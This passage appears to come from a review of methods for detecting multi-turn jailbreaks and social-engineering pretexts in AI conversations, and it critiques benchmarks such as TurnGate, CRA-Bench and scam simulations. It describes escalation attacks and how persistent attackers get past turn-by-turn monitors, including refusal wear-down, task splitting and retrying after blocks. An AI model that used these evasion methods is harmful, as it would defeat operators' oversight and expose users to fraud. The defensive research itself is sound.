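| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Same model, trained only on labels for whole conversations | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading both sides and the unsent reply | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
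| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Labels for individual turns helped. The model trained only on whole-conversation labels missed few attacks, but it blocked more than a third of the harmless users. Reinforcement learning then halved the number of missed attacks while blocking almost no additional harmless users, though it blocked about two thirds of the newly caught attacks early and only a third at the closure turn.

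Blocking a real attack early is still a success for the operator. Early blocking harms honest users, and the column for harmless conversations already measures that harm. TurnGate has a miss rate of 17.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 16.6 percent, by the ordinary definitions, on a deliberately difficult test.

The case for reading the reply is weaker than the paper suggests. With access to the replies, GPT-5.2 caught 21 percent of the attacks and blocked 17 percent of the harmless conversations, barely better than blocking at random. It separated the two groups better with only the user's messages and a different prompt. This shows that access to the replies helps little when a scorer hasn't been trained to use them, but because the prompts differed, it doesn't show that the replies hurt performance.

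TurnGate also performs worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50 percent of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21 percent for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41 percent of the chemistry attacks and blocked 26 percent of the harmless chemistry conversations, compared with 12 percent and 3 percent for the chemistry version.

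Persistent attackers did much better than the results on recorded conversations suggest. Shen and colleagues let the automated attacker respond to TurnGate's blocks by backing up and trying another line of questioning. The attacker reached its goal in 26 percent of cases with one round of five attempts, and in almost 68 percent with five rounds. The other defenses did worse in the same test, but an operator who lets a blocked user start again immediately would lose much of TurnGate's protection.

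Shen and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible, but an assistant that normally displays its reply word by word would have to hold it back until the scorer had read the whole reply.

### The path of a conversation

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, ask whether a scorer can work without the content of the messages. They convert each message, from either side, into a point in a space where texts with similar wording or meaning lie close together, so a conversation becomes a path through that space. The scorer receives only measurements of the path, such as its total length, how direct it is, whether it loops back, and when its sharpest jumps occur. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a probability.

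The classifier was tested on 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four language models, and it predicts which attacks will succeed. Because the data include no harmless conversations, the classifier never has to distinguish them from attacks, and the results don't show whether a curious student's questions follow a different path from a manipulator's.

The classifier initially reached an AUROC of 0.99, mostly because it had learned to measure conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns (a turn here is a message with its reply), while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference because the classifier could use the path length instead, which increases with the number of steps.

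Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the first six turns of attacks that had lasted at least that long. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. It was about the same whether the points came from simple word counts or from a large embedding model, so a scorer of this kind would need little compute. But only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful attacks lasted at least six turns, so the result applies to slow attacks and not to the quick ones, which were far more common.

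Some of the signal appears early, with an AUROC of 0.61 from the first two turns and 0.65 from the first four. Llama Guard 4 was at chance with four turns, which Ozmen and Majumdar take as a sign that content filters can't detect the signal early on. The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama Guard was built to recognize harmful content, not to predict which of two attacks will work.

An AUROC of 0.65 is too low to justify blocking anyone, but it might be enough to decide which conversations to send to a slower scorer. The more useful lesson is that removing the turn count from a scorer's input doesn't stop it from using a difference in length between attacks and harmless conversations, such as the one in DeepContext's test set.

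### What they can see, when they act and whom they stop

These experiments used different attacks, target models and harmless conversations, so the designs can't be ranked by their scores. They can still be compared by what each has access to and whom its developers tested it on.

| Design | What it reads | What it carries between turns | When it can act | Harmless users in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
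| DeepContext | User's messages | Fixed-size memory | Before the reply | Ordinary chats, shorter than the attacks |
| Hierarchical detector | Both sides, last 24 messages | The encoded turns | Before the reply | Ordinary chats and some that resemble attacks |
| THRD | Both sides | Recent scores and judgments | Before the reply, but judges each reply after sending it | Single questions |
| TRACE | Both sides | The transcript | Before the reply | Mostly single questions on sensitive topics |
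| STREAM | Both sides | The transcript | Before the reply, with a warning | Exam questions |
| TurnGate | Both sides and the unsent reply | The transcript | Before sending the reply | Conversations matched to the attacks |
| PsychoPass | Both sides, as points on a path | The path | After about two turns | None |

For the help-desk chat, a scorer needs the desk's reply, which shows that the desk changed the number. DeepContext does not receive that reply, so it would have to infer the change from what the user asks next. The other designs do receive it, but PsychoPass keeps only the reply's position relative to the other messages, which is unlikely to reveal what the desk did.

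The earlier a scorer acts, the less evidence it has. Designs that act before the assistant replies have to predict what the reply would give away, while TurnGate can check the reply itself. In a help desk that can change records, even TurnGate's check might come too late if the agent updates the number before writing its reply. The scorer would have to approve the action as well as the text.

The last column matters most to people with honest but awkward questions. All the harmless conversations in TurnGate's test resemble attacks, and it blocked one in six of them. The hierarchical detector's false-positive rate of 2.8 percent is not directly comparable, because more than 80 percent of its harmless test conversations are general ones from public collections. About 1,400 of the 8,182 were chosen or written to resemble attacks or touch on sensitive subjects. If all of the roughly 230 false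 alarms fell in that group, its false-positive rate would be 16 percent. The true rate is probably lower, but the overall figure isn't enough to rule out 16 percent.

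## Checks on whether the benchmarks measure the right thing

A scorer can do well on a test without recognizing manipulation if the harmful and harmless conversations also differ in some simpler way. The *PsychoPass* classifier, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.99 mostly by measuring length.

### Counting turns

A widely used dataset shows the same problem more clearly. For *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 expand each of 1,400 harmful prompts into a dialogue with three user turns. The harmful question comes last and refers to something mentioned earlier, for example by saying "a person with this condition" instead of naming the illness. A public collection based on this work, the CoSafe rollouts, contains 1,800 conversations with models' replies.

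Mishra and colleagues found that all 750 conversations labeled as gradual escalation in the collection have three user turns, while the other 1,050 have one. Counting user turns therefore gives an AUROC of 1. Their formula reached 0.9999, largely because it measures how far a conversation has moved from its opening, which is always zero when there is only one turn.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored only 0.66 when given the full transcripts. Many of the 1,050 conversations labeled negative are direct attacks that ask for something harmful in a single message. A judge that detects harm will flag those too, so on this dataset it does worse than a program that only counts messages, up to three.

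The formula failed when the conversations were the same length. Mishra and colleagues compared the 750 attacks with 132 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by ChatGPT users. All the conversations had three user turns. The AUROC fell to 0.083, far below chance, because ordinary users changed the subject more than the attackers did.

Ozmen and Majumdar estimate how much of the *PsychoPass* result came from length. If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

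AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a *d* of 3.35, and the 0.70 that remained at equal length corresponds to 0.74. If length and the shape of the path contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²)/3.35², or about 95 percent. This is a rough figure because the 0.70 comes only from attacks that lasted at least six turns. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend that researchers report results both with and without equal lengths, which would have exposed the CoSafe problem immediately.

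### Benign twins with eight turns

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to remove the length difference between harmful and benign conversations. Its first version has 1,200 conversations, each with eight user turns and their replies. Half are harmful and cover three of the types described earlier: splitting a forbidden task into parts, wearing down refusals, and collecting private details. The other half are benign counterparts on similar topics. Because every conversation has the same number of turns, counting turns gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

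One of the three signals tested on these conversations is drift, which is one minus the cosine similarity between an embedding of the user's opening aim and an embedding of the conversation's current state. Drift is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

The accumulation signal tracks what the replies disclose about each person, organization or place. Each detail has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The formula multiplies the total weight disclosed about a person by the square of the share of that person's profile now known, then divides by the maximum possible weight. If all details have the same weight, the result for one person is the cube of that share, so half a profile scores 0.125 and a complete one scores 1.

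The third signal detects refusals by keyword, fits a straight line to them over the last six turns, and rises when they become rarer. Mishra and colleagues compared this signal with Llama Guard 3's verdicts on 200 samples. The two agreed on only 11.5 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip, though perfect agreement was not to be expected because a refusal and an unsafe exchange are different things.

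After rescaling, the formula gives drift a weight of 0.35, accumulation 0.45 and falling refusals 0.20. Its overall AUROC was 0.598, but results varied widely by attack type, from 0.159 on private details to 0.985 on split tasks and 1.000 on worn-down refusals. The harmless conversations paired with the private-details attacks were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the software found more names and places in them than in the conversations about invented targets.

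Drift alone had an AUROC of exactly zero on the private-detail conversations, so reversing its scores would have separated the positive and negative examples perfectly. Conversations in the two groups have the same length and similar topics, but a scorer could still separate them without using any definition of a privacy violation.

### Why the wording had to change

CRA-Net, the learned alternative, is a small recurrent network, so like DeepContext it carries a memory from turn to turn. For each turn it receives eight numbers instead of the text: the three signals, the length of the reply, the position in the conversation, the count of newly mentioned names, the probability of a refusal and a score from an ordinary message filter. During training, a second network learns to predict the turn count from CRA-Net's memory, while CRA-Net learns to make that prediction fail.

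CRA-Net reached 0.993 on the first version of the benchmark, but the 9,600 user messages in that version had only 1,197 distinct wordings, one of which appeared 200 times. A network could learn the numbers each template tends to produce, so Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates. This raised the number of distinct user messages to 3,359. They kept the length, topics and pace of the attacks the same.

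The table shows both versions. The false-positive rates use thresholds that caught 90 percent of attacks in separate validation data.

| Scorer | AUROC, original | AUROC, reworded | False-positive rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net without the turn-count safeguard | 0.881 | 0.931 | 24.2% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
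| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

Rewording lowered CRA-Net's AUROC by 0.16 overall, and on split tasks the AUROC fell to 0.417, below chance. CRA-Net DA adds another safeguard that makes the attack type hard to guess from the network's memory, and its overall result didn't change. The turn-count safeguard improved results on the original version and worsened them on the reworded one. Every conversation has eight user turns, so this safeguard had no length difference to remove, and some of these changes may just be variation between training runs.

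GPT-4o-mini's perfect score is a reason to doubt that the benchmark is difficult. If a small, older model can separate every harmful conversation from every harmless one, the twins can't be very similar. Mishra and colleagues gave the model only full transcripts, so it's unclear whether one message would have been enough. If so, those conversations don't meet the researchers' definition of accumulated risk, which requires every turn to look harmless by itself.

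Their most optimistic result uses a later version with five attack types and 2,000 conversations. They chose a threshold of 0.492 for CRA-Net DA on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations and report that it caught every test attack while flagging none of those same conversations. At 0.476, it flagged all 1,000, so a small shift in scores could raise the false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent. They also report 90 percent recall at the lower threshold and 100 percent at the higher one, but raising a threshold can't increase recall. Perhaps the 90 percent is the target they set instead of a measured result.

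### The transfer test

Mishra and colleagues tested whether training on CRA-Bench carries over to other conversations. They combined the 750 CoSafe attacks with 222 ShareGPT conversations to make a set of 972, all with three user turns. CRA-Net, trained only on the reworded CRA-Bench, reached an AUROC of 0.919 on this set, and CRA-Net DA reached 0.929. Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.996 on the five-type CRA-Bench to 0.695 on the combined set, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.992 on CRA-Bench and 0.997 on the combined set.

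The drop for Llama Guard 3 shows that a nearly perfect result on synthetic conversations may not hold on other data. The result for CRA-Net is harder to interpret because Mishra and colleagues call the attacks human-authored, but Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the dialogues and edited by hand only those that its safety mechanisms had interfered with. The test is therefore probably closer to one of transfer between two machine-written datasets.

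The harmful and harmless conversations also come from different sources. The weighted formula had an AUROC of 0.063 on this test, so reversing its scores would give 0.937, slightly better than either version of CRA-Net. But the reversed formula would mostly flag conversations that stay on topic and mention few names, which is not the same as recognizing manipulation. CRA-Net receives related numbers, along with the length of each reply, and may have relied partly on these to tell the sources apart.

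CRA-Net also needed a new threshold. With the threshold chosen on CRA-Bench, it caught 20.7 percent of the attacks and flagged 1.8 percent of the harmless conversations. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the attacks also flagged 16.2 percent of the harmless conversations. An operator would need labeled examples from its own traffic to find such a threshold.

The results list an AUROC of 0.997 for Qwen3Guard and a false-positive rate of 100 percent at 90 percent recall, which can't both be correct. If catching 90 percent of attacks required flagging every harmless conversation, the AUROC could be at most 0.95, even with the most favorable treatment of tied scores.

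### When the source gives away the answer

Many other tests combine sources like this. Corll compared attacks built from single-prompt data with real WildChat conversations. The human-written set that Zhang and colleagues used takes its attacks from MHJ and its harmless conversations from WildChat.

The test set in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* is much broader, but none of the named outside datasets supplies both attacks and harmless conversations. UltraChat and WildChat provide 70 percent of the harmless conversations and none of the attacks. The developers generated about 55 percent of the attacks themselves, but only 15 percent of the harmless conversations. They removed overlaps with the training data, so the detector can't rely on recognizing repeated text, but it could still recognize the style of a source.

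Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this can matter for single prompts. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Fomin compared the usual method, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out.

The AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 for Llama 3.1 8B, and by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points across the four models. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6 percent accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so the source alone determined the label for prompts from those datasets.

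Accuracy also fell outside those eleven datasets, on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. On one of them, it dropped from 94.5 to 69.1 percent. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including one related to the safeguard in CRA-Net DA, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. Conversations might behave differently from single prompts, but they also contain more clues to their source, such as length and the style of the replies.

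### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test, leaving one attack type out of training at a time. The table gives CRA-Net's AUROC on the left-out type, using the reworded conversations.

| Type left out | Trained on two other types | Trained on four other types |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Worn-down refusals | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Private details | 0.076 | 0.418 |
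| Adopting a persona | | 0.745 |
| Hiding a request among long distractions | | 0.636 |

Wearing down refusals was the only type of attack that CRA-Net detected well without training on examples of it, because falling refusals are a fairly direct signal of that attack, whatever the topic. On split tasks and private details, CRA-Net usually gave the attack a lower score than the harmless conversation, even after training on four other types, so an operator using it against a new kind of attack might do better by choosing conversations at random.

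More variety raised the average over the original three types from 0.384 to 0.586. CRA-Net DA averaged 0.647 over all five types, compared with 0.628 for the ordinary version, so the extra safeguard made little difference. Mishra and colleagues accept that their results don't support using CRA-Net on unfamiliar attacks without retraining. TurnGate also performed worse when it moved between chemistry and cybersecurity, though its losses were smaller.

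### Attempted harm and achieved harm

If the help desk refuses to change the new employee's number and she gives up, the conversation contains a failed attempt at fraud. An operator looking for impostors would label it harmful, but one looking for compromised accounts would not.

CoSafe labels each dialogue by whether the user attempts to draw out a harmful reply, not by whether the model gives one. Yu and colleagues tested five models on its dialogues, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 11 percent for Llama 3 to 53.5 percent for Alpaca, an older model. Llama 3 gave harmful replies more often to the original single prompts, at 34.9 percent. If the rollouts contain many safe replies, a guard that judges the reply could correctly call those exchanges safe and still get a worse score. This may explain some of Llama Guard 3's drop in the transfer test.

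*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes its training labels as marking achieved harm, meaning that at least one reply contains harmful content the user obtained through manipulation. But the labels also follow each source's own definition, and some sources count attempts. In use, the detector doesn't receive the last reply, so if the harm appears only there, it has to predict whether that reply will be harmful.

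Datasets also differ in how they label a conversation with a single bad message. Corll included 60 conversations with one attack sentence among several ordinary messages and labeled them harmless, because the formula was meant to detect persistent attacks. The Zscaler developers labeled such conversations as jailbreaks, so no scorer could satisfy both definitions.

The treatment of failed runs can change a benchmark's results. Sheta and colleagues started 200 Crescendo attacks, but 51 crashed and left only the original harmful request, stated outright. Including those 51 would have raised the AUROC for scoring single messages from 0.50 to 0.59, so they left the crashed runs out of their main results. They also found jailbreak templates among the supposedly harmless WildChat conversations and kept them as part of normal traffic, so some of the false alarms in their results may be correct detections.

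### Persistence

Much of the success of multi-turn attacks probably comes from repeated attempts, one of which may work by chance without any gradual plan. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one attack method may outperform another because of better prompts, a better way of choosing the next step or a larger search budget.

The TurnGate experiments fit this explanation. The attacker's success rate rose from 26 percent in the first round to 68 percent after five. Five independent rounds at 26 percent each would give a 78 percent chance of at least one success, so the rise doesn't require the attacker to have learned from its failures.

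Some of the measured gains from conversation scoring may therefore come from detecting that a user keeps trying, rather than from tracking how the steps fit together. In about a tenth of the attacks used to train the Zscaler detector, a user rephrases a refused request until the model complies. In the tests of THRD, shuffling the conversation history barely changed the success rate of attacks, which suggests that the system does not depend on following a gradual plan.

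A help desk should probably still pay attention to persistence, such as someone asking for the same exception five times. But honest people who are locked out of their accounts also keep asking, and a patient impostor may need to ask only once.

Some datasets have the opposite problem because they leave out failed attempts. In the Crescendo attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar used, the attacker could delete a refused exchange and retry up to twice, so the recorded conversation contains only the successful path. A live log could include those refusals, but testing on the cleaned-up version doesn't show whether a scorer would detect them.

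### What a convincing test would need

The harmful and harmless conversations should come from the same process. For a help desk, researchers could give some participants a genuine reason to change a phone number and others a false reason, then have them all talk to the same agent under the same rules. Some participants in both groups should be persistent, change the subject or write at length. A harmful and a harmless conversation with identical text would still be impossible to tell apart, but researchers could count such pairs instead of leaving them out.

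Researchers should report the main result beside simple baselines that use only the number of turns, the length of the replies or the most suspicious single message. If the data come from several sources, they should also include a classifier trained to recognize the source. They could also shuffle the messages or remove the repeated requests. If the scores hardly change, the scorer probably isn't following the order of the steps. Testing on an attack type and a dataset that are both absent from training would show how much the scorer depends on familiar examples.

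Each conversation needs separate labels for whether someone attempted harm and whether the target gave away anything harmful. If the target did, the labels also need to record the turn where it happened, so that researchers can tell whether an alarm came in time.

Researchers should set the threshold before the test and include enough harmless conversations to measure rare false positives. Even if a scorer flagged none of the 222 harmless conversations in the transfer test, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false positives.

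## Simulated pretexts, scams and deceptive AI agents

Testing whether a scorer can recognize an impostor requires conversations whose true intent is known. Real ones are hard to get because companies seldom share them, and nobody may recognize a successful impostor's transcript as fraud. Researchers therefore often have language models play both the manipulator and the target. The researchers know the intent of every conversation because they wrote the instructions, and they can change one thing at a time, such as the target's personality, without anyone losing money. They can also generate honest conversations in the same way, which removes some of the clues about a conversation's source that weaken other benchmarks.

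Simulated speakers mostly follow their instructions, so if researchers tell the manipulator to be pushy or the target to be naive, the results partly reflect those instructions. Some models refuse to play a swindler, and conversations limited to about ten messages can't represent a manipulator who spends weeks building trust.

### False recruiters, funders and journalists

In an early simulation of this kind, *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 1,400 LinkedIn conversations. In each, a stranger contacts someone as a possible research collaborator, a funder, a journalist or a recruiter, with either honest or malicious intent. In 840 of the conversations one model wrote both sides, and in the other 560 two models took turns.

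In the first group, honest strangers also asked for personal or confidential information, but for a legitimate reason. In the second group, only the malicious strangers had instructions to ask for it, so a scorer could tell many of the malicious conversations from the honest ones just by looking for a request.

Three annotators each labeled 400 of the conversations. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In about one conversation in seven, at least one annotator found the intent highly ambiguous. The detection tests used these annotated conversations, apparently with the majority verdict as the label. If so, an impostor who convinced two of the three annotators is labeled harmless, and a scorer is not penalized for missing that impostor.

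Ai and colleagues' detector, ConvoSentinel, works in three steps:

1. A small model checks each of the stranger's messages for a request for sensitive information.
2. For each request found, a second model, Llama 2 7B, reads the message together with the five messages before it and three similar excerpts from labeled conversations. It decides whether the request is malicious.
3. A final model reads the whole conversation, along with the list of requests and the verdicts on them, and decides whether the conversation is an attack.

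The first step is turn-level scoring and the last is cumulative scoring. In the help-desk chat, the request for a login code would probably trigger the first step. The excerpt in the second step would then include the desk's decision to add the new phone number, but only the final model would receive the opening message, in which the caller says who she is.

On 360 test conversations, ConvoSentinel with GPT-4-Turbo as its final model reached an F1 of 0.80, averaged over the malicious and harmless classes. GPT-4-Turbo alone reached 0.75, or 0.78 when its prompt included two labeled examples. ConvoSentinel's 0.02 lead over the two-example prompt amounts to only about seven conversations, so it could easily be chance. But ConvoSentinel used 318,000 prompt tokens, compared with 826,000 for the two-example prompt. It also reached an F1 of 0.74 after just five messages of conversations that usually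 had eleven.

With the weaker Llama 2 as the final model, ConvoSentinel reached 0.73. Ai and colleagues also tried replacing the final step with a simple rule that flags a conversation when more than a fifth of its requests look malicious. That reached 0.75, slightly better than having Llama 2 read the whole conversation. In conversations with four requests or fewer, one malicious verdict is enough to pass the threshold, so the rule is the same as the any-turn rule. For a weak model, most of the benefit seems to have come from judging each request in a short excerpt beside similar examples.

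In the same experiments, more than 90 percent of the simulated targets gave away at least some sensitive information in conversations whose malicious intent was clear. Ai and colleagues had instructed each target, played by GPT-4-Turbo, to act as "a regular person who is too gullible and trusting of strangers". The figure therefore mostly shows that GPT-4-Turbo can follow that instruction, although Ai and colleagues conclude that language models are highly vulnerable.

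### Victims with different personalities

In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated victims more varied personalities. Each victim was high or low in one trait from the Big Five, a standard model of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The attacker posed as a recruiter, a funder or a journalist and wanted personal details, financial information or details of patents and trademarks. The dataset has 1,350 conversations, 900 of them malicious. Each lasts ten turns, where a turn is a message and its reply.

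Two people and a language model rated how far each attack succeeded. They counted an attack as highly successful if the victim gave away sensitive information, and as partially successful if the victim withheld it but still seemed to believe the attacker. The partial category is useful because a patient manipulator may want only to gain the victim's trust in a first conversation.

Highly agreeable and highly conscientious victims gave away the most information. Kumarage and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulation is realistic, since studies of people have found similar patterns. However, the instructions for an agreeable victim already describe someone who puts other people's needs first. The human studies they cite on conscientiousness are mixed, and some link falling for phishing to *low* conscientiousness, so either result would have matched some of them.

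The SE-OmniGuard detector uses four models. Three small worker models (Llama 3 8B) each read the conversation and answer one yes-or-no question, giving a reason. The first checks whether the stranger is exploiting the victim's personality, the second looks for known tactics such as urgency or flattery, and the third looks for attempts to get sensitive information. A larger controlling model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads the conversation and the three answers, and rates how malicious the conversation is from 1 to 10.

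The table compares SE-OmniGuard with ConvoSentinel, which Kumarage and colleagues updated with newer models. The last two columns are calculated from SE-OmniGuard's published accuracy and F1, assuming that half of the test conversations were malicious. The baselines' scores are consistent with that assumption, although two thirds of the full dataset is malicious.

| Stranger's role | ConvoSentinel, accuracy | SE-OmniGuard, accuracy | SE-OmniGuard, miss rate | SE-OmniGuard, false-positive rate |
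|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 71% | 74.0% | about 10% | about 42% |
| Journalist | 61% | 83.5% | about 28% | about 5% |
| Recruiter | 69% | 86.5% | about 16% | about 11% |
| All | 68% | 81.3% | about 18% | about 19% |

SE-OmniGuard's overall gain over ConvoSentinel is large, but its gain in the funder scenario is small, and it flagged about two in five honest funders. The worker that looks for known tactics may be part of the reason, because the list of tactics includes authority and generosity, which an honest offer of money also naturally involves.

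GPT-4o-mini without any workers or examples had an accuracy of 57.8 percent. By the same calculation, it caught about 16 percent of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless conversations. Some of SE-OmniGuard's advantage may therefore come simply from making the same model flag more conversations. Comparing AUROC would have shown whether it does, but the baselines gave only yes-or-no answers.

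SE-OmniGuard also received each victim's true personality, which an operator would have to guess from earlier conversations. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge this and call the system a proof of concept. They don't report results without the personality worker, so it's unclear whether knowing the personality helped.

Partially successful attacks were the hardest to detect. Attackers could be subtle with trusting victims, but often repeated the request openly when a victim resisted, which gave the scorer more evidence. An operator who tests a scorer mostly on failed attempts would therefore overestimate how well it detects attacks that at least partly succeed.

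### Ten kinds of scam in two languages

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger simulation, with 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. Its ten types of scam come from categories published by China's Ministry of Public Security, such as false investments, online romance and police impersonation. Each of eight language models played the scammer against every model, including itself. A conversation could last up to ten turns, each made up of the scammer's message and the victim's reply.

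The model playing the scammer ended each conversation and labeled the outcome. Two trained annotators then checked the label against the transcript and could correct it, but they couldn't continue a conversation that the model had ended too soon.

| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim identified the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| The conversation ended without either | 29.6% | 41.3% |
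| The conversation broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Success means the victim agreed to do what the scammer wanted. In one published example, the victim promises to open an account and make a small test deposit. Most of the breakdowns happened because a model's safety rules interrupted the role-play. Leaving those conversations out raises the success rate to 5.7 percent in Chinese and 6.8 percent in English.

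Yuan and colleagues warn against reading these rates as estimates of how well real scams work. The choice of models alone changes the rates a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 14.5 percent of its English conversations as the scammer, and Qwen-Max in less than 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT models are missing because they refused, from the first message, to play a scammer.

Yuan and colleagues used software to group similar texts into topics, then sorted the topics into ten categories of strategy for scammers and ten for victims. The table pairs seven of the scammers' strategies with the responses that most directly oppose them.

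| Scammer's strategy | Chinese | English | Victim's response | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a private channel | 81% | 84% | Resisting the move or involving a trusted third party | 95% | 71% |
| Displaying professional credentials | 78% | 84% | Doubting the credentials | 78% | 74% |
| Creating urgency | 51% | 78% | Delaying | 38% | 54% |
| Asking for sensitive data | 49% | 45% | Disclosing as little as possible | 50% | 41% |
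| Disguising a payment as a routine fee | 38% | 49% | Checking unusual payments | 28% | 38% |
| Invoking official rules | 23% | 18% | Verifying identity independently | 48% | 53% |
| Building rapport | 17% | 20% | Keeping an emotional distance | 18% | 19% |

These percentages are rough because each side of a conversation received a single topic, and a topic could belong to several families. A conversation therefore counts toward every family linked to its topic, whether or not each strategy appears in it. The scammers' figures also partly reflect their instructions. The published sample prompt, for a scammer posing as customer service, includes moving to another app, asking for codes and applying time pressure.

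Yuan and colleagues also calculated how often each response followed each strategy in the next turn. These rates differed between the two languages, most of all after rapport building. But because the researchers assigned topics to all of one side's turns together, the rates probably reflect which strategies and responses occurred in the same conversations more than which response a strategy provoked.

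The simulated victims almost never treated ending the conversation as an option at any point. They did so in none of the Chinese conversations and 1.8 percent of the English ones. Usually they questioned the scammer and kept talking. Language models are trained to reply, so this may be weak evidence about people, who can hang up.

### Noticing a scam and detecting one

A simulated victim that identifies a scam has a different role from a scorer. The victim takes part in the conversation, so its questions can push the scammer into an obvious lie that a passive reader could not have prompted. It also has its own goal, such as finding out about a parcel, which may distract it. It counts as noticing the scam only if it says so.

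A model can avoid falling for a scam without identifying it. In English, DeepSeek-R1 identified only 30 percent of the scams but fell for fewer than 1 percent, while Llama 3.1 405B identified 20 percent and fell for 8 percent. An operator who measured safety by identification rate would find the two models fairly similar.

The scam simulation also contains no honest callers, so it gives no false-positive rate, and a victim who accused every caller of fraud would get a perfect score.

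Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested separate models as defenders of someone looking for a home to rent. They wrote 20 rental scenarios and made 15 versions of each, for 300 conversations in total. In 60 of these the landlord or agent is legitimate. In the rest, one link in the chain of trust fails:

- The contact is not who they claim to be, or has no authority to act for the organization they name.
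- The contact may be a real agent but has no control over this particular property.
- There isn't enough independent evidence to tell whether the offer is genuine.
- The contact and the property are real, but the payment or application goes through an unauthorized channel.

Each version also comes in suspicious, neutral and reassuring wording, so a defender that relied on tone would give different answers to the same problem. Xu, Zafar and colleagues fixed all the messages in advance so that every defender received the same evidence. At up to five points in the conversation, the defender read everything so far and chose to continue, verify, warn or stop. It also named the link it judged to have failed. Any choice except "continue" counted as an intervention.

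| Defender | Scams with an intervention | Legitimate conversations with an intervention | Scams with the right link named at the first intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 8B intervened more often in legitimate conversations than in scams. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer Claude models have since replaced, missed only nine of 240 scams, all involving a contact who had no control over the property. It named the failed link equally well under all three kinds of wording. When Claude and the two GPT models intervened in a scam, they always did so before the contact made the harmful request, early enough for the renter to act on it.

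This is among the better evidence that a separate scorer can detect a pretext in time while rarely flagging honest people, because the legitimate conversations closely resemble the deceptive ones. Suggesting verification is a mild step, though, and a system that blocked conversations would need stronger evidence. Claude's false-positive rate is based on a single error in 60 legitimate conversations. The researchers also revised or rejected any conversation without a single clear label, which would tend to exclude impostors whose stories are perfectly consistent.

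Xu, Zafar and colleagues then gave each defender the finished transcript and asked for one judgment. GPT-4.1-mini now named the right link in 31 of the 60 conversations with a false identity or authority, but advised the renter to continue in every one of them. GPT-4o reported a failed link in all 60 legitimate conversations, yet also advised continuing in all 60. Its false-positive rate would therefore be 100 percent if an operator used its answer about the link, and 0 percent if the operator used its advice.

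Some defenders did worse when they judged the finished transcript than when they judged the conversation five times along the way, even though the finished transcript contains at least as much evidence as any earlier part. This may be because a defender that judges five times has more chances to intervene and also receives its own earlier answers. Neither version used turn-level scoring, so the comparison doesn't show what conversation history adds.

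### Auditing an AI worker

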